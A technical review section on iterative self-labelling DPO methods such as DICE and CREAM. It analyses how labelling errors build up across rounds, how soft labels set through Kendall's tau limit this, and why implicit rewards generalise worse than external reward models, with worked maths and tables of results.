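DICE depends on its first DPO run. Chen and colleagues warn that the whole pipeline can collapse if that run leaves the model with a poor implicit reward, and they note that a poor reward model can do the same to ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their experiments don't show how good the first run has to be, because both starting models were public checkpoints already trained on UltraFeedback with an established recipe.

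Improvement did not continue beyond three rounds, counting the original DPO run as the first. A third round of self-labelling lowered Llama's score from 27.55% to 20.61% and Zephyr's from 20.71% to 14.02%, only 1.3 points above where Zephyr had started.

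## The case that labelling errors build up from round to round

Critics of self-labelling expect results like DICE's third-round losses. Wang and colleagues make the critics' case most fully in CREAM, published in October 2024. They point out that nothing in the loop guarantees correct labels. The checkpoint has to pick a winner and a loser for every prompt, even when all the answers are equally good, and the next checkpoint trains on that choice as if it were reliable. They suspect that the resulting bias accumulates, and that this is why models of around 7 billion parameters can stop improving after a few rounds.

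### How a coin toss becomes a preference

Suppose two answers to a prompt are equally good, but the checkpoint gives the first an implicit reward 0.02 higher than the second. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this margin implies a 50.5% probability that the first answer is preferred. The self-label records only that the first answer is preferred, not the probability. If retraining widens the margin to 0.8, the probability rises to 69%. The next checkpoint would then repeat the label with much more confidence, although the loop has gained no new information about either answer.

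In practice, the same pair rarely recurs, because every round samples new answers. A label affects later rounds through whatever the network generalised from it. If the first answer happened to contain a numbered list, training may raise the reward for lists in general. The next checkpoint would then write more lists and also rank them higher.

The DPO loss does little to protect against this. The size of each pair's training step is proportional to σ(−margin). If the developer uses the same reference model for scoring and training, this factor starts at 0.495 for the tied pair and 0.047 for a pair with a margin of 3, so training gives the most weight to the least certain labels. If the developer resets the reference, the factor starts at 0.5 for both pairs.

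Ties seem to be bad training data. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind DICE, had a 7-billion-parameter translation model write 32 translations of each sentence, then scored them with an automatic quality measure. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to the clear ones made DPO less effective. The same happened with summaries, where they treated the pairs with the smallest implicit-reward margins as ties.

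However, the margins on the tied translations stayed close to zero during training, so the jump from 0.02 to 0.8 is not guaranteed. A network can't easily learn labels that follow no pattern. Self-labels are probably easier to fit because the model's own reward gives them a pattern, but this experiment didn't test them.

The group also found that a model trained only on clear pairs usually gave new ties a preference close to 0% or 100%. This is worse for the loop, because a checkpoint may be almost certain about a tied pair in the first round, before any errors have built up.

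### Labelling and learning as two steps

Wang and colleagues describe the loop as minimising a single loss over two things, the model's parameters θ and a labelling function z. For two answers to the same prompt, z is 1 if the first is the preferred one and 0 if the second is. Write d for the first answer's reward minus the second's. Apart from a term for supervised fine-tuning, the loss for the pair is

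−z · log σ(d) − (1 − z) · log σ(−d)

The same formula covers ordinary preference training, where people supply z, and training on AI feedback, where a model such as GPT-4 does. In the self-labelling loop, the model supplies it, and each round has two steps:

1. In the labelling step, keep the parameters fixed and choose the labels that make the loss as small as possible.
2. In the learning step, keep the labels fixed and train the parameters to make the loss as small as possible.

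The labelling step always adopts the current model's own ranking, because the label with the lowest loss is by definition the one that agrees with the model. For the tied pair, labelling the first answer as the winner gives a loss of 0.683 and labelling the second gives 0.703, so the step picks the first.

Wang and colleagues prove that this procedure converges. Neither step can raise the loss:

L(θₜ₊₁, zₜ₊₁) ≤ L(θₜ, zₜ₊₁) ≤ L(θₜ, zₜ)

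Since the loss can't fall below zero either, its value has to settle somewhere.

But the argument doesn't involve human preferences. The loss measures only how strongly the model fits its own labels. If a model ranks every pair backwards, the labelling step adopts that ranking, the learning step widens the margins, and the loss falls towards zero exactly as it would for a model that ranks every pair correctly.

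The proof has another gap. Its chain of inequalities compares losses on one fixed set of answers, but the real loop samples new answers from each checkpoint, so the loss can rise between rounds.

To limit this kind of self-agreement in image classifiers, the earlier paper *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* recommends keeping a minimum number of properly labelled examples in every training batch, in addition to using mixup. DICE's replayed pairs serve a similar purpose. CREAM uses human-written examples only at the start, so it needs another way to limit self-agreement.

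### Pulling the labels towards 50/50

If the damage comes from treating doubtful labels as certain, one remedy is to penalise confidence. CREAM adds this term to the loss for each pair:

−log σ(d) − log σ(−d)

It is smallest when d is zero, where the model assigns both answers the same probability of winning. Apart from a constant, it equals twice the KL divergence between a fair coin and the model's predicted preference.

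Give the penalty a weight λ, and suppose the label names the first answer as the winner. The two parts of the loss combine into

−(1 + λ) · log σ(d) − λ · log σ(−d)

Dividing everything by 1 + 2λ leaves the minimum in the same place and turns the two weights into fractions that add up to one:

−C · log σ(d) − (1 − C) · log σ(−d), where C = (1 + λ) / (1 + 2λ)

This is the DPO loss with a soft label that puts weight C on the first answer and 1 − C on the second. When λ = 0, C is 1 and the loss is ordinary DPO. As λ grows, C falls towards one half. The paper's text mistakenly gives C as 0 when λ = 0, probably because its appendix uses C for the weight on the reversed label.

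As with any soft label, the loss is lowest where the implied preference matches the label, so C caps the model's confidence. Giving a pair less weight doesn't cap it, because a DPO loss multiplied by 0.25 still falls as the margin grows, and the model just takes smaller steps in the same direction.

### Using the previous checkpoint as a second opinion

The developer still has to choose C. With several independent reward models, the developer could base C on how often they disagree, but a self-labelling loop has only its own checkpoints. CREAM therefore ranks the same answers with the latest checkpoint and the previous one, and sets C by how well the two rankings agree.

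The measure of agreement is Kendall's τ. For every possible pair of answers, check whether the two rankings put them in the same order. Then subtract the number of disagreements from the number of agreements and divide by the number of pairs. Identical rankings give τ = 1 and exactly reversed ones give τ = −1. CREAM uses

C = (τ + 1) / 2

which is just the share of pairs that both checkpoints put in the same order.

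For example, suppose the latest checkpoint ranks five answers P, Q, R, S, T from best to worst, and the previous one ranks them Q, P, R, T, S. Of the ten possible pairs, the checkpoints disagree on two (P and Q, S and T) and agree on eight. So τ is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6, and C is 0.8. The training pair is P over T, the latest checkpoint's best and worst answers, with 80% of the weight on P and 20% on T. The loss for that pair is lowest at a margin of about 1.4.

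CREAM averages the rates over all prompts and uses the result for every pair in the round, rather than applying each prompt's own rate. If a second prompt had a rate of 0.4, both prompts would get 0.6. This fits the tied-pair argument poorly, because it softens the clear pairs as much as the ties. Wang and colleagues also provide code for a separate rate per prompt, but that version did worse on Llama-3, with an average score of 82.24% after two rounds of self-labelling, against 83.37% for standard CREAM. They think the average is a less noisy estimate.

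The step from the penalty to Kendall's τ is also less exact than it appears. The penalty can only produce values of C between one half and 1, while the agreement rate can range from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues connect the two by setting λ to the share of pairs on which the checkpoints disagree and approximating C as 1 − λ, which is accurate when λ is small. If the checkpoints disagree on 61% of pairs, the exact formula gives C = 0.73, but the approximation gives 0.39. At 0.39, the loss favours the answer that the latest checkpoint ranked last, which is much more than a pull towards 50/50.

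CREAM measures implicit rewards against the initial model. In the first round, the previous checkpoint is the initial model, so its implicit rewards are all zero, and CREAM uses its log-probabilities to rank answers instead. Long answers tend to have low log-probabilities and high implicit rewards, so this ranking may disagree with the implicit-reward ranking simply because the answers differ in length.

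### Results after two rounds

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on about 3,400 human-written examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. They then ran two rounds of self-labelling on 21,000 unlabelled prompts, which combined the prompts from those examples with training questions from five tests. Four of the tests (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and SIQA) cover science or everyday situations, and GSM8K consists of grade-school maths problems. Each model sampled five answers to each prompt.

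The plain loop uses the same implicit reward as CREAM but with hard labels. For comparison, an "Oracle" version takes its labels from InternLM2, an external reward model, with help from the correct answers to the training questions. The table gives the average accuracy on the five tests, in percent.

| Method | Llama-2, round 1 | Llama-2, round 2 | Llama-3, round 1 | Llama-3, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
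| Plain loop | 48.00 | 40.08 | 80.99 | 80.71 |
| Plain loop with a penalty on large probability changes | 48.40 | 48.08 | 81.03 | 81.81 |
| Soft labels with a hand-picked C | 48.22 | 49.95 | 80.89 | 81.29 |
| CREAM | 48.83 | 50.51 | 81.72 | 83.37 |
| Oracle labels | 58.86 | 59.35 | 83.09 | 82.12 |

Before any self-labelling, the fine-tuned models scored 49.35% (Llama-2) and 80.24% (Llama-3).

The Llama-2 results are strong evidence that wrong labels can ruin the loop. The plain loop lost more than 9 points over two rounds, while the same kind of loop with Oracle labels gained 10, so fresh answers and repeated DPO worked well for this model as long as something else supplied the labels. Wang and colleagues also tested a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, whose score fell from 55.41% to 49.33% with the plain loop and rose to 57.46% with CREAM.

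The 7-billion-parameter model's scores fell unevenly. OpenBookQA fell from 63.2% to 49.2% and ARC-Easy from 60.4% to 46.6%, but GSM8K fell by less than two points. The tests require an exact match, so some of the drop could come from a drift in how the model formats its answers. That would still be a failure of the labels, but a different one from favouring false answers.

The evidence from Llama-3 is much weaker. The plain loop lost only 0.28 points between the first and second rounds, which is within the sampling error of roughly half a point. The Oracle version lost 0.97 points between the same rounds, mostly on maths, so a small decline in the second round can happen even with much better labels.

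CREAM beat the plain loop on both models. On Llama-2 it did little more than prevent the collapse, finishing 1.2 points above the fine-tuned model and 8.8 points below the Oracle version. On Llama-3 it gained 3.1 points and finished ahead of the Oracle version. The hand-picked value of C also prevented the collapse on Llama-2, so most of the benefit there came from using soft labels. On Llama-3, measuring agreement instead of hand-picking C added about two points. Keeping hard labels but giving every pair less weight helped Llama-3 about as much as the hand-picked C did. The best such run reached 81.32%, about two points below CREAM.

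### Do successive checkpoints agree?

If the loop passes errors from one checkpoint to the next, this should be visible in the checkpoints' rankings. Wang and colleagues compared successive Llama-3 checkpoints by their average agreement rate C and by how often both the best and the worst answer stayed the same.

| Comparison | C, plain loop | C, CREAM | Same best and worst, plain loop | Same best and worst, CREAM |
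|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints before and after round 1 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 3% | 19% |
| Checkpoints before and after round 2 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 12% | 59% |

Two random rankings of five answers would agree on half of the pairs on average, and would have the same best and worst answers 5% of the time. Successive checkpoints in the plain loop agreed on fewer than half of the pairs.

Wang and colleagues read this as proof that the plain loop's labels contain noise. But the result doesn't fit the account in which each checkpoint inherits the last one's preferences and strengthens them, because successive checkpoints should then agree more and more, including on their mistakes. The low agreement rates fit better with another process that Wang and colleagues describe, in which random noise flips the preference between two tied answers back and forth from round to round. This flipping can still do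 harm, because each round trains the model on hard labels that treat an arbitrary preference as certain.

If a preference flips between checkpoints, agreement and C fall, and CREAM softens the labels. But a mistaken preference that both checkpoints share raises agreement, so CREAM gives the label more weight.

These measurements also have problems. Spearman's coefficient, another measure of agreement between rankings, normally has the same sign as Kendall's τ, but Wang and colleagues report a Spearman coefficient of 0.36 and a τ of −0.22 for the plain loop's first comparison. They also give two values for CREAM's first-round rate, 0.73 in the main results and 0.39 in an appendix. If the training used 0.39, then 61% of the weight went to the reversed labels, and Llama-3 gained 1.5 points by learning mostly from the opposite of its own ranking, which would be surprising for a method built on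 self-labelling.

CREAM's high rates of agreement between checkpoints could also be partly due to small updates. Soft labels limit how much the model changes each round, and two nearly identical checkpoints will rank answers in nearly the same order whether or not that order is right.

### Six checkpoints

The clearest sign that labelling errors build up comes from Llama-3, on which Wang and colleagues ran both loops for three more rounds. Average accuracy was as follows.

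| Round of self-labelling | Plain loop | Change | CREAM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.99 | +0.75 | 81.72 | +1.48 |
| 2 | 80.71 | −0.28 | 83.37 | +1.65 |
| 3 | 79.32 | −1.39 | 83.65 | +0.28 |
| 4 | 75.55 | −3.77 | 83.08 | −0.57 |
| 5 | 68.59 | −6.96 | 82.73 | −0.35 |

The plain loop lost more accuracy in each round than in the one before. By the end, its accuracy on GSM8K had fallen from 78.4% to 59.3%, though a developer who stopped after two rounds would have seen almost none of that drop. The damage seems to compound, as one would expect if a worse labeller produces worse labels, which then produce an even worse labeller.

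Running out of new prompts may have contributed to the collapse. CREAM used about 9,600 prompts in each of the five rounds, or about 48,000 in total, but only 21,000 were available, so the later rounds must have reused many of them. But the CREAM method lost less than a point after its peak under the same conditions, so repeated prompts can't be the main cause.

Its agreement rate stayed between 0.81 and 0.92 after the first round. With C = 0.92, the labels are close to hard ones, and the loss is lowest at a margin of about 2.4. A loose cap on confidence may be enough to prevent a runaway loop, but separating the effect of the cap from that of a better start would require a test with C fixed at 0.9 from the second round onwards.

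### Which errors accumulate

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) deliberately added errors to preference data. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered performance by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered performance by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of labels were wrong and did harm only when the labels were completely random. A mediocre labeller can therefore improve a model in one round, because random errors tend to cancel out and the correct labels outnumber them.

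Errors probably build up over several rounds only if they are biased in the same direction each time. The preference for long answers that Chen and colleagues found in DICE is an error of this kind. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that noise can also accumulate during training when developers update the reference model every round, as in DICE.

Labelling errors can also build up with an external labeller. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) trained a version of Llama-3-8B with iterative DPO, using a separate reward model that was biased towards certain kinds of formatting. One round on 20,000 pairs made the model about as biased as ordinary DPO on 60,000 pairs, and further rounds increased the bias. Fresh answers in each round help training move the model towards whatever the labeller scores highly, whether or not people prefer it too. A self-labelling loop has the same weakness, and its labeller's scoring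 can also change as the policy changes.

Soft labels may not help much with errors like these. CREAM's loss has the same form as conservative DPO (cDPO), an earlier method that assumes a fixed share of labels have been flipped at random. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) tested cDPO and two other alternatives to the DPO loss on grade-school maths with unreliable supervision. It found them less effective than they may be against random noise, because the errors were systematic. Accuracy with ordinary DPO fell from 35.9% to 34.1% over four rounds.

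There is also a mathematical argument that repeated self-training must strengthen a model's biases. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) traces it to research on iterated learning, where each generation learns from what the previous one produced. If every learner starts with the same prior and updates it by Bayes' rule, what they learn gradually drifts towards that prior. Ren and colleagues proved in 2024 that language models would do the same if their learning from examples in a prompt approximates Bayesian inference. Networks trained by gradient descent on ranked pairs may not meet that condition.

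Experiments suggest the outcome depends on the type of training. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, and then repeatedly trained them on their own output. With supervised fine-tuning, the trait usually stayed the same or faded. With DPO, it often grew with each round, sometimes to an extreme. The models' answers mostly remained coherent, although in some runs the sentences became much shorter.

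In the main version of the DPO experiment, after a first round that planted the trait, Roe and colleagues labelled the latest checkpoint's answer as chosen and the initial model's answer as rejected. The models didn't rank their own answers. Still, an implicit reward measured against the initial model favours much the same answers, since it is highest for those that training has made more probable. A self-labelling loop favours them less directly, because it chooses among answers that all come from the latest checkpoint.

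The trait's growth mostly disappeared when Roe and colleagues restarted every round from the initial model and carried over only the data. The one exception combined a large dataset with a constant learning rate, and there the trait stopped growing after the second round. DICE, SPA and CREAM all continue training from the latest checkpoint.

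## How often the model's own labels are right

The damage from labelling errors depends partly on how common they are, which is hard to measure inside the loop because nobody has labelled the new answers. Researchers have either asked a stronger model to judge a sample of these answers or tested implicit rewards on existing preference data. The implicit reward did better than an external reward model on the judged sample, but mostly did worse on the existing data.

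### Agreement with GPT-4o

Chen and colleagues took 500 pairs of Zephyr's own answers from the first round of DICE and asked GPT-4o which answer in each pair was better. They then counted how often three labellers gave the same verdict.

| Labeller | Preference data it learned from | Agreement with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr's implicit reward | About 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs | 69.8% |
| Reward model built from the same SFT model | The same pairs | 62.4% |
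| Public reward model | 555,000 pairs | 65.6% |

Guessing would give 50%. Each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the implicit reward's lead over the reward model trained on the same data is unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead over the public model is 21 pairs out of 500, which might be due to chance.

The choice of pairs also helps the implicit reward. Each DICE pair consists of the answers it scored highest and lowest out of sixteen, after the length correction, so it separates the two clearly. Another reward model might give those two similar scores but clearly separate a different two from the same sixteen. In a real loop, each labeller would choose its own best and worst. The 69.8% is therefore a fair estimate of how often DICE's first-round labels match GPT-4o's, but the other two figures probably understate how well those models would label pairs they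 had chosen themselves.

Chen and colleagues conclude only that the implicit reward is a competitive choice for labelling a model's own answers. They accept that external reward models do better over a wider range of tasks when preference data is plentiful, and mention one trained on a million pairs.

A label can agree with GPT-4o's and still be wrong. A labeller trained on UltraFeedback has learned GPT-4's preferences, and GPT-4o probably shares many of them. This overlap could contribute to the labeller's lead over the public reward model, but it can't explain the lead over the reward model trained on the same pairs.

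The test also doesn't show how often people would agree with the labels. Suppose GPT-4o matches a typical person's choice 70% of the time, about the rate that Rafailov and colleagues found for GPT-4 on summaries, and the self-labels match GPT-4o's choice 70% of the time. If the self-labels' disagreements with GPT-4o are unrelated to GPT-4o's disagreements with people, the labels match people's choices 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Depending on how the disagreements overlap, the figure could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. The test is better evidence about AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model is the judge.

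The 69.8% figure also covers only the first round and may not hold in DICE's second round, when the score reflects training on self-labelled pairs.

Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels suggest that one round of DPO should still help when about 30% of labels are wrong, if the errors are random. Wang and colleagues similarly report that CREAM's rankings were right at most 70% of the time.

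### Tests on other people's preference data

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they left open how well it generalises to unfamiliar data compared with methods that learn an explicit reward function. Their first results suggested it did about as well, but they called for a fuller study.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of reward in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained each of three models on one of three preference datasets, once with DPO and once as an external reward model. Then they measured how often each reward ranked pairs correctly, on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on five other datasets. These are the results after training on UltraFeedback, in percent.

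| Starting model | Held-out pairs: implicit | Held-out pairs: external | Other datasets: implicit | Other datasets: external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemma-7B | 79.9 | 82.5 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 |

On held-out pairs, the implicit reward and the external reward model were equally accurate when averaged over all nine combinations of model and training dataset, and the external model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons. On the other datasets, the external model was 2.8 points more accurate on average and did better in over 90% of the comparisons.

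The Mistral row is the most relevant to DICE, because Zephyr was trained from the same SFT model on the same dataset. Lin and colleagues found no difference between the two kinds of reward on held-out pairs, whereas Chen and colleagues found the implicit reward 7.4 points ahead on Zephyr's own answers. The disagreement may come partly from how DICE chooses its pairs and partly from training, since Lin and colleagues tuned both kinds of reward and Chen and colleagues used a software library's recommended settings for theirs.

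Both labellers were 12 to 15 points less accurate on other datasets, a drop several times larger than the gap between the two labellers. Some of that drop probably reflects disagreement between the people and models who labelled the datasets, rather than a failure to generalise. A self-labelling loop that moves to very different prompts could still lose more accuracy from the move than from its choice of labeller.

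The implicit reward was sometimes more accurate than the external reward model. With Gemma-2B trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots, the implicit reward was about one percentage point more accurate on UltraFeedback and on another chat dataset, Nectar. It also scored higher on RewardBench, with 60.1% against 56.3%. But with UltraFeedback as the training data, the implicit reward scored lower on RewardBench, with 63.8% against 69.4%, and on the reasoning questions, with 71.7% against 83.0%.

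Lin and colleagues ran two further tests with Gemma-2B, one changing only the prompts and the other only the answers. In the first, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In the second, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had Llama-3-8B models write the answers, including one trained with iterative DPO, and used GPT-4's labels as the correct ones. The implicit reward did worse in both tests. The second test resembles a self-training loop, except that a checkpoint in the loop scores its own answers rather than another model's.

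### Ranking answers that the model can't write

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, showed that the gap is not explained by the difference between writing good answers and recognising them. That explanation is intuitive because raising an answer's implicit reward means raising its probability relative to the reference model, so the model might have to learn to write good answers, while an external reward model only has to recognise them.

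Razin and colleagues used a task in which checking an answer is generally much easier than finding one. The answer was a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. They trained Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, on 1,000 networks of ten points, with a valid route as the chosen answer and an invalid one as the rejected answer. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the pairs correctly and the external reward model 98.0%. Given one attempt per network to write a route itself, the DPO-trained model never produced a correct one, even for the networks it had trained on.

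This is possible because the implicit reward depends on a ratio of probabilities. Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward can separate every right answer from every wrong one by a margin δ even if training multiplies the total probability of the right answers by no more than exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained model might still write one only once in 45 million, which is too rare to expect in practice.

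This only partly helps a self-labelling loop, because the model ranks answers it wrote itself. If all sixteen are wrong, the chosen answer will be wrong even with a perfect ranking.

### Why the implicit reward depends on wording

Razin and colleagues trace the gap to how the two rewards use the network. A language model turns the text it has processed so far into a long list of numbers, called a hidden representation. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar lists. An external reward model multiplies each number in the list for the complete answer by a learned weight and adds up the results. An implicit reward instead uses the probability that the model assigns to each token of the answer.

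To see what difference this makes, Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step on a single pair changes the reward of some other answer y. They simplified the problem by freezing the hidden representations, so that training changes only the final layer. For an external reward model, the change is

Δr(y) = s · ⟨ h(y), h(y⁺) − h(y⁻) ⟩

Here h is the hidden representation of an answer together with its prompt, y⁺ and y⁻ are the chosen and rejected answers, and s is a positive number that sets the step size. The angle brackets denote the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the products to measure how well the lists line up. So y gains reward if its representation lines up better with the chosen answer's than with the rejected answer's, and its exact words matter only through that representation.

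For an implicit reward, the change is a sum over every pairing of a token in y with a token in the training answers. Each term multiplies the similarity of the text before the two tokens by a coefficient ρ. For a token a in y and a token b in the chosen answer,

ρ = 1[a = b] − p(a) − q(b) + Σ p(v) · q(v)

The first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 if they differ. The probabilities p are the model's next-token predictions at b's position, and q are those at a's position. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Terms for the rejected answer have the same form but with a minus sign.

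Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 50%, "sure" 40% and a third word 10% at both positions, and the chosen answer has "yes". If y also has "yes", ρ is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42, so this term raises y's reward. If y has "sure", ρ is 0 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48, so the term lowers y's reward even though the two words mean the same thing here. Probabilities at one position add up to one, so making "yes" more likely takes probability away from the alternatives, and the most likely alternatives are often synonyms.

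Razin and colleagues also proved that, when answers are one token long, the implicit reward always gives equal scores to two tokens that never appeared as answers in training. This tie counts as 50% accuracy. An external reward model can still rank the two tokens correctly if the hidden representations separate good answers from bad ones.

In an experiment with real models, Razin and colleagues used prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Chosen answers expressed agreement, in sentences such as "A truthful reply is yes", and rejected answers expressed disagreement. After training, both the external reward model and the implicit reward ranked these sentences perfectly. When the sentences were replaced with paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly", the external reward model still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward ranked about 2% correctly.

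That is far worse than guessing, so training must have pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction. The test was deliberately narrow, with 80 training prompts, eight fixed sentences and 50 passes over the data. No developer would build preference data this way. But training updated the whole network, so the effect doesn't depend on frozen representations.

### Paraphrase, translation and new subjects

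In a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase or translate the answers in the test pairs and added maths and code questions from other datasets. The table shows the average accuracy in percent.

| Test pairs | Implicit | External |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held out | 64.6 | 75.2 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 57.9 | 68.7 |
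| UltraFeedback, in French | 61.6 | 64.5 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| Maths (RewardBench) | 73.7 | 51.3 |
| Maths (RewardMATH) | 59.3 | 59.4 |
| Code (RewardBench) | 83.0 | 75.4 |

The external reward model did better than the implicit reward whenever the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. Razin and colleagues include the held-out pairs here, because new answers to similar questions differ from the training answers mostly in wording. When the subject changed, the implicit reward did as well or better, a result they don't fully explain and leave to future work.

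They repeated the experiment, training on 1,000 maths pairs from RewardMATH. Both rewards ranked 97% of held-out pairs correctly. On RewardBench's maths pairs, which come from a different source, the external reward model scored 98.8% and the implicit reward 51.5%. The implicit reward had scored 73.7% on the same source after training on general chat, so training on maths seems to have made it worse at ranking maths answers written in another style.

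Two other differences between the rewards did not explain the gap. It remained when Razin and colleagues removed the reference model from the implicit reward, and when they trained the external reward model on the representations of every token instead of only the full answer.

They also trained models to judge whether an answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. These models behaved much like external reward models, with 71.4% accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs and 66.6% on the paraphrased and translated ones. The weakness therefore seems to come from scoring an answer by the probabilities of its own tokens. A language model can avoid it by judging the answer after reading it, as in prompted judging, though these models were trained specifically for this.

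### Which of these changes occur in a loop

DICE and SPA take their prompts from UltraFeedback, which is also the source of their seed data, so the subject matter hardly changes. The new answers are worded differently, because other models wrote the ones in the seed data. The held-out and paraphrased tests are therefore the closest match to this setting, and the implicit reward was almost 11 points behind on them.

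CREAM's maths and science prompts are a bigger change of subject. The implicit reward performed better under such changes in experiments by Razin and colleagues. But their implicit rewards came from preference pairs, so the results may not apply to CREAM's first implicit reward, which did not.

The amount of seed data may explain part of the conflict with DICE. Razin and colleagues trained for five passes over 2,000 pairs, while Lin and colleagues used much larger datasets and found no gap on held-out pairs. More pairs cover more ways of wording an answer, which should make the implicit reward less dependent on any one wording. SPA also started with only 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, so its first labels may have been right closer to 65% of the time than 80%. SPA still improved its model, so labels of that quality can be good enough for a few rounds.

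Lin and colleagues also compared the two labellers in iterative DPO. They trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback and had it write eight answers to each new prompt. They then trained it on the best and worst answers, as ranked by either its implicit reward or an external reward model, and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Labeller | After the first DPO run | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
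| Implicit reward | 10.09 | 11.02 | 11.13 |
| External reward model | 10.09 | 13.56 | 13.86 |

The external reward model finished 2.7 points ahead of the implicit reward, though each score has a standard error of more than a point. This result is limited evidence about loops like DICE because the algorithm computes the implicit reward from the first DPO model and uses it in both rounds, so the labeller doesn't change with the policy. The algorithm also doesn't correct for length, and DICE barely improved Zephyr without that correction. In SPA, by contrast, the implicit reward finished ahead of the external PairRM.

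A fairer comparison would let each labeller pick its own best and worst answers from the same samples in every round, then ask people to check the labels.

### When DPO can't use unreliable labels

Label accuracy matters more if the model has already learned mistakes that DPO needs to correct. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* tested this by using small language models to supervise larger ones. A small model wrote the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, and a classifier built from the same small model compared pairs of answers for DPO. The tasks were grade-school maths, database queries, and following instructions safely. In one setting, a 2-billion-parameter model supervised one of 7 billion.

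Fine-tuning worked fairly well, and the larger models outperformed the small models that had taught them. DPO then added little or nothing in all four settings, and sometimes made the model worse. On the maths task, DPO improved the same fine-tuned model when the comparisons were always correct, so the unreliable labels were a large part of the problem.

Adjusting β didn't solve the problem in this experiment. With correct comparisons, a low β worked best because it let the model move far from its starting point. With unreliable comparisons, a low β led the model to fit the labelling errors. Only a high β gave any improvement, but it also prevented the large changes needed to undo the mistakes in the demonstrations. A self-labelling loop that resets its reference model every round has the same problem, since resetting can have the effect of lowering β.

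The paper's alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the same kind of comparison to improve the demonstrations.

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it didn't train on, so that it can't simply repeat answers it has memorised.
3. Compare each new answer with the existing demonstration, using the unreliable labeller.
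4. Replace the demonstration if the labeller prefers the new answer, but change no more than 15% of the dataset in one round.
5. Fine-tune a new model from the original pretrained one on the updated dataset, and repeat.

The comparisons don't have to be very accurate for this to work. Suppose that exactly one of the two answers is right for each of 100 prompts, and that the existing demonstration is the right one for 50 of them. With no cap on replacements, a labeller that chooses correctly 70% of the time would raise the number of right answers from 50 to 70. A wrong choice puts one bad demonstration in the dataset, whereas a reversed DPO pair pushes the model away from a good answer. Each new model also starts from the pretrained model, so it doesn't inherit the previous one's weights.

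Label refinement beat DPO in all four settings. It still needed a labeller, and the model got worse when new answers replaced old ones without any comparison.

The result held when people supplied the labels. Online workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute for each comparison. Over two rounds, label refinement kept improving the model, while DPO either improved it slowly or levelled off after an early gain, depending on β.

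None of these labels came from the policy's own implicit reward, so the experiments show the effects of unreliable labels but don't measure how reliable self-labels are. In the DPO runs, the researchers used only the 15% of comparisons in which the classifier was most confident. On the maths task, accuracy after one round was 36% with those comparisons and 32% with all of them.

### Giving the labeller new information

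An external reward model can be retrained as the policy changes. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and gave each solution the score of its lowest-scoring step. In every round, DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, marked the steps in about 7,500 new maths solutions from the latest policy. Tu and colleagues retrained the reward model on these marks, used it to label pairs for DPO, and repeated the process with the resulting policy.

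Qwen2.5-7B's average score on the maths tests rose from 62.7% to 65.8% over three rounds. The reward model also got better at finding wrong steps, and by the third round it beat another reward model trained on a large public dataset of marked solutions. The policy and the labeller improved together, as supporters of self-labelling hope, but DeepSeek-V3 supplied new information about right and wrong steps each round.

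The gain over a single round was fairly small. The best single-round method reached 64.0%, up from 56.7% for the untrained model. It used the reward model's scores but also checked final answers, and it used high-scoring wrong solutions as the rejected answers in pairs. This corrects the labeller's errors where the policy could exploit them. Labels from checking final answers alone gave 63.0%, and those from the process reward model alone gave 62.8%, so a good learned labeller did almost as well as an answer key.

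Tu and colleagues also reversed some of the preference labels at random. Accuracy after one round of DPO changed little when few labels were reversed but fell sharply when many were.

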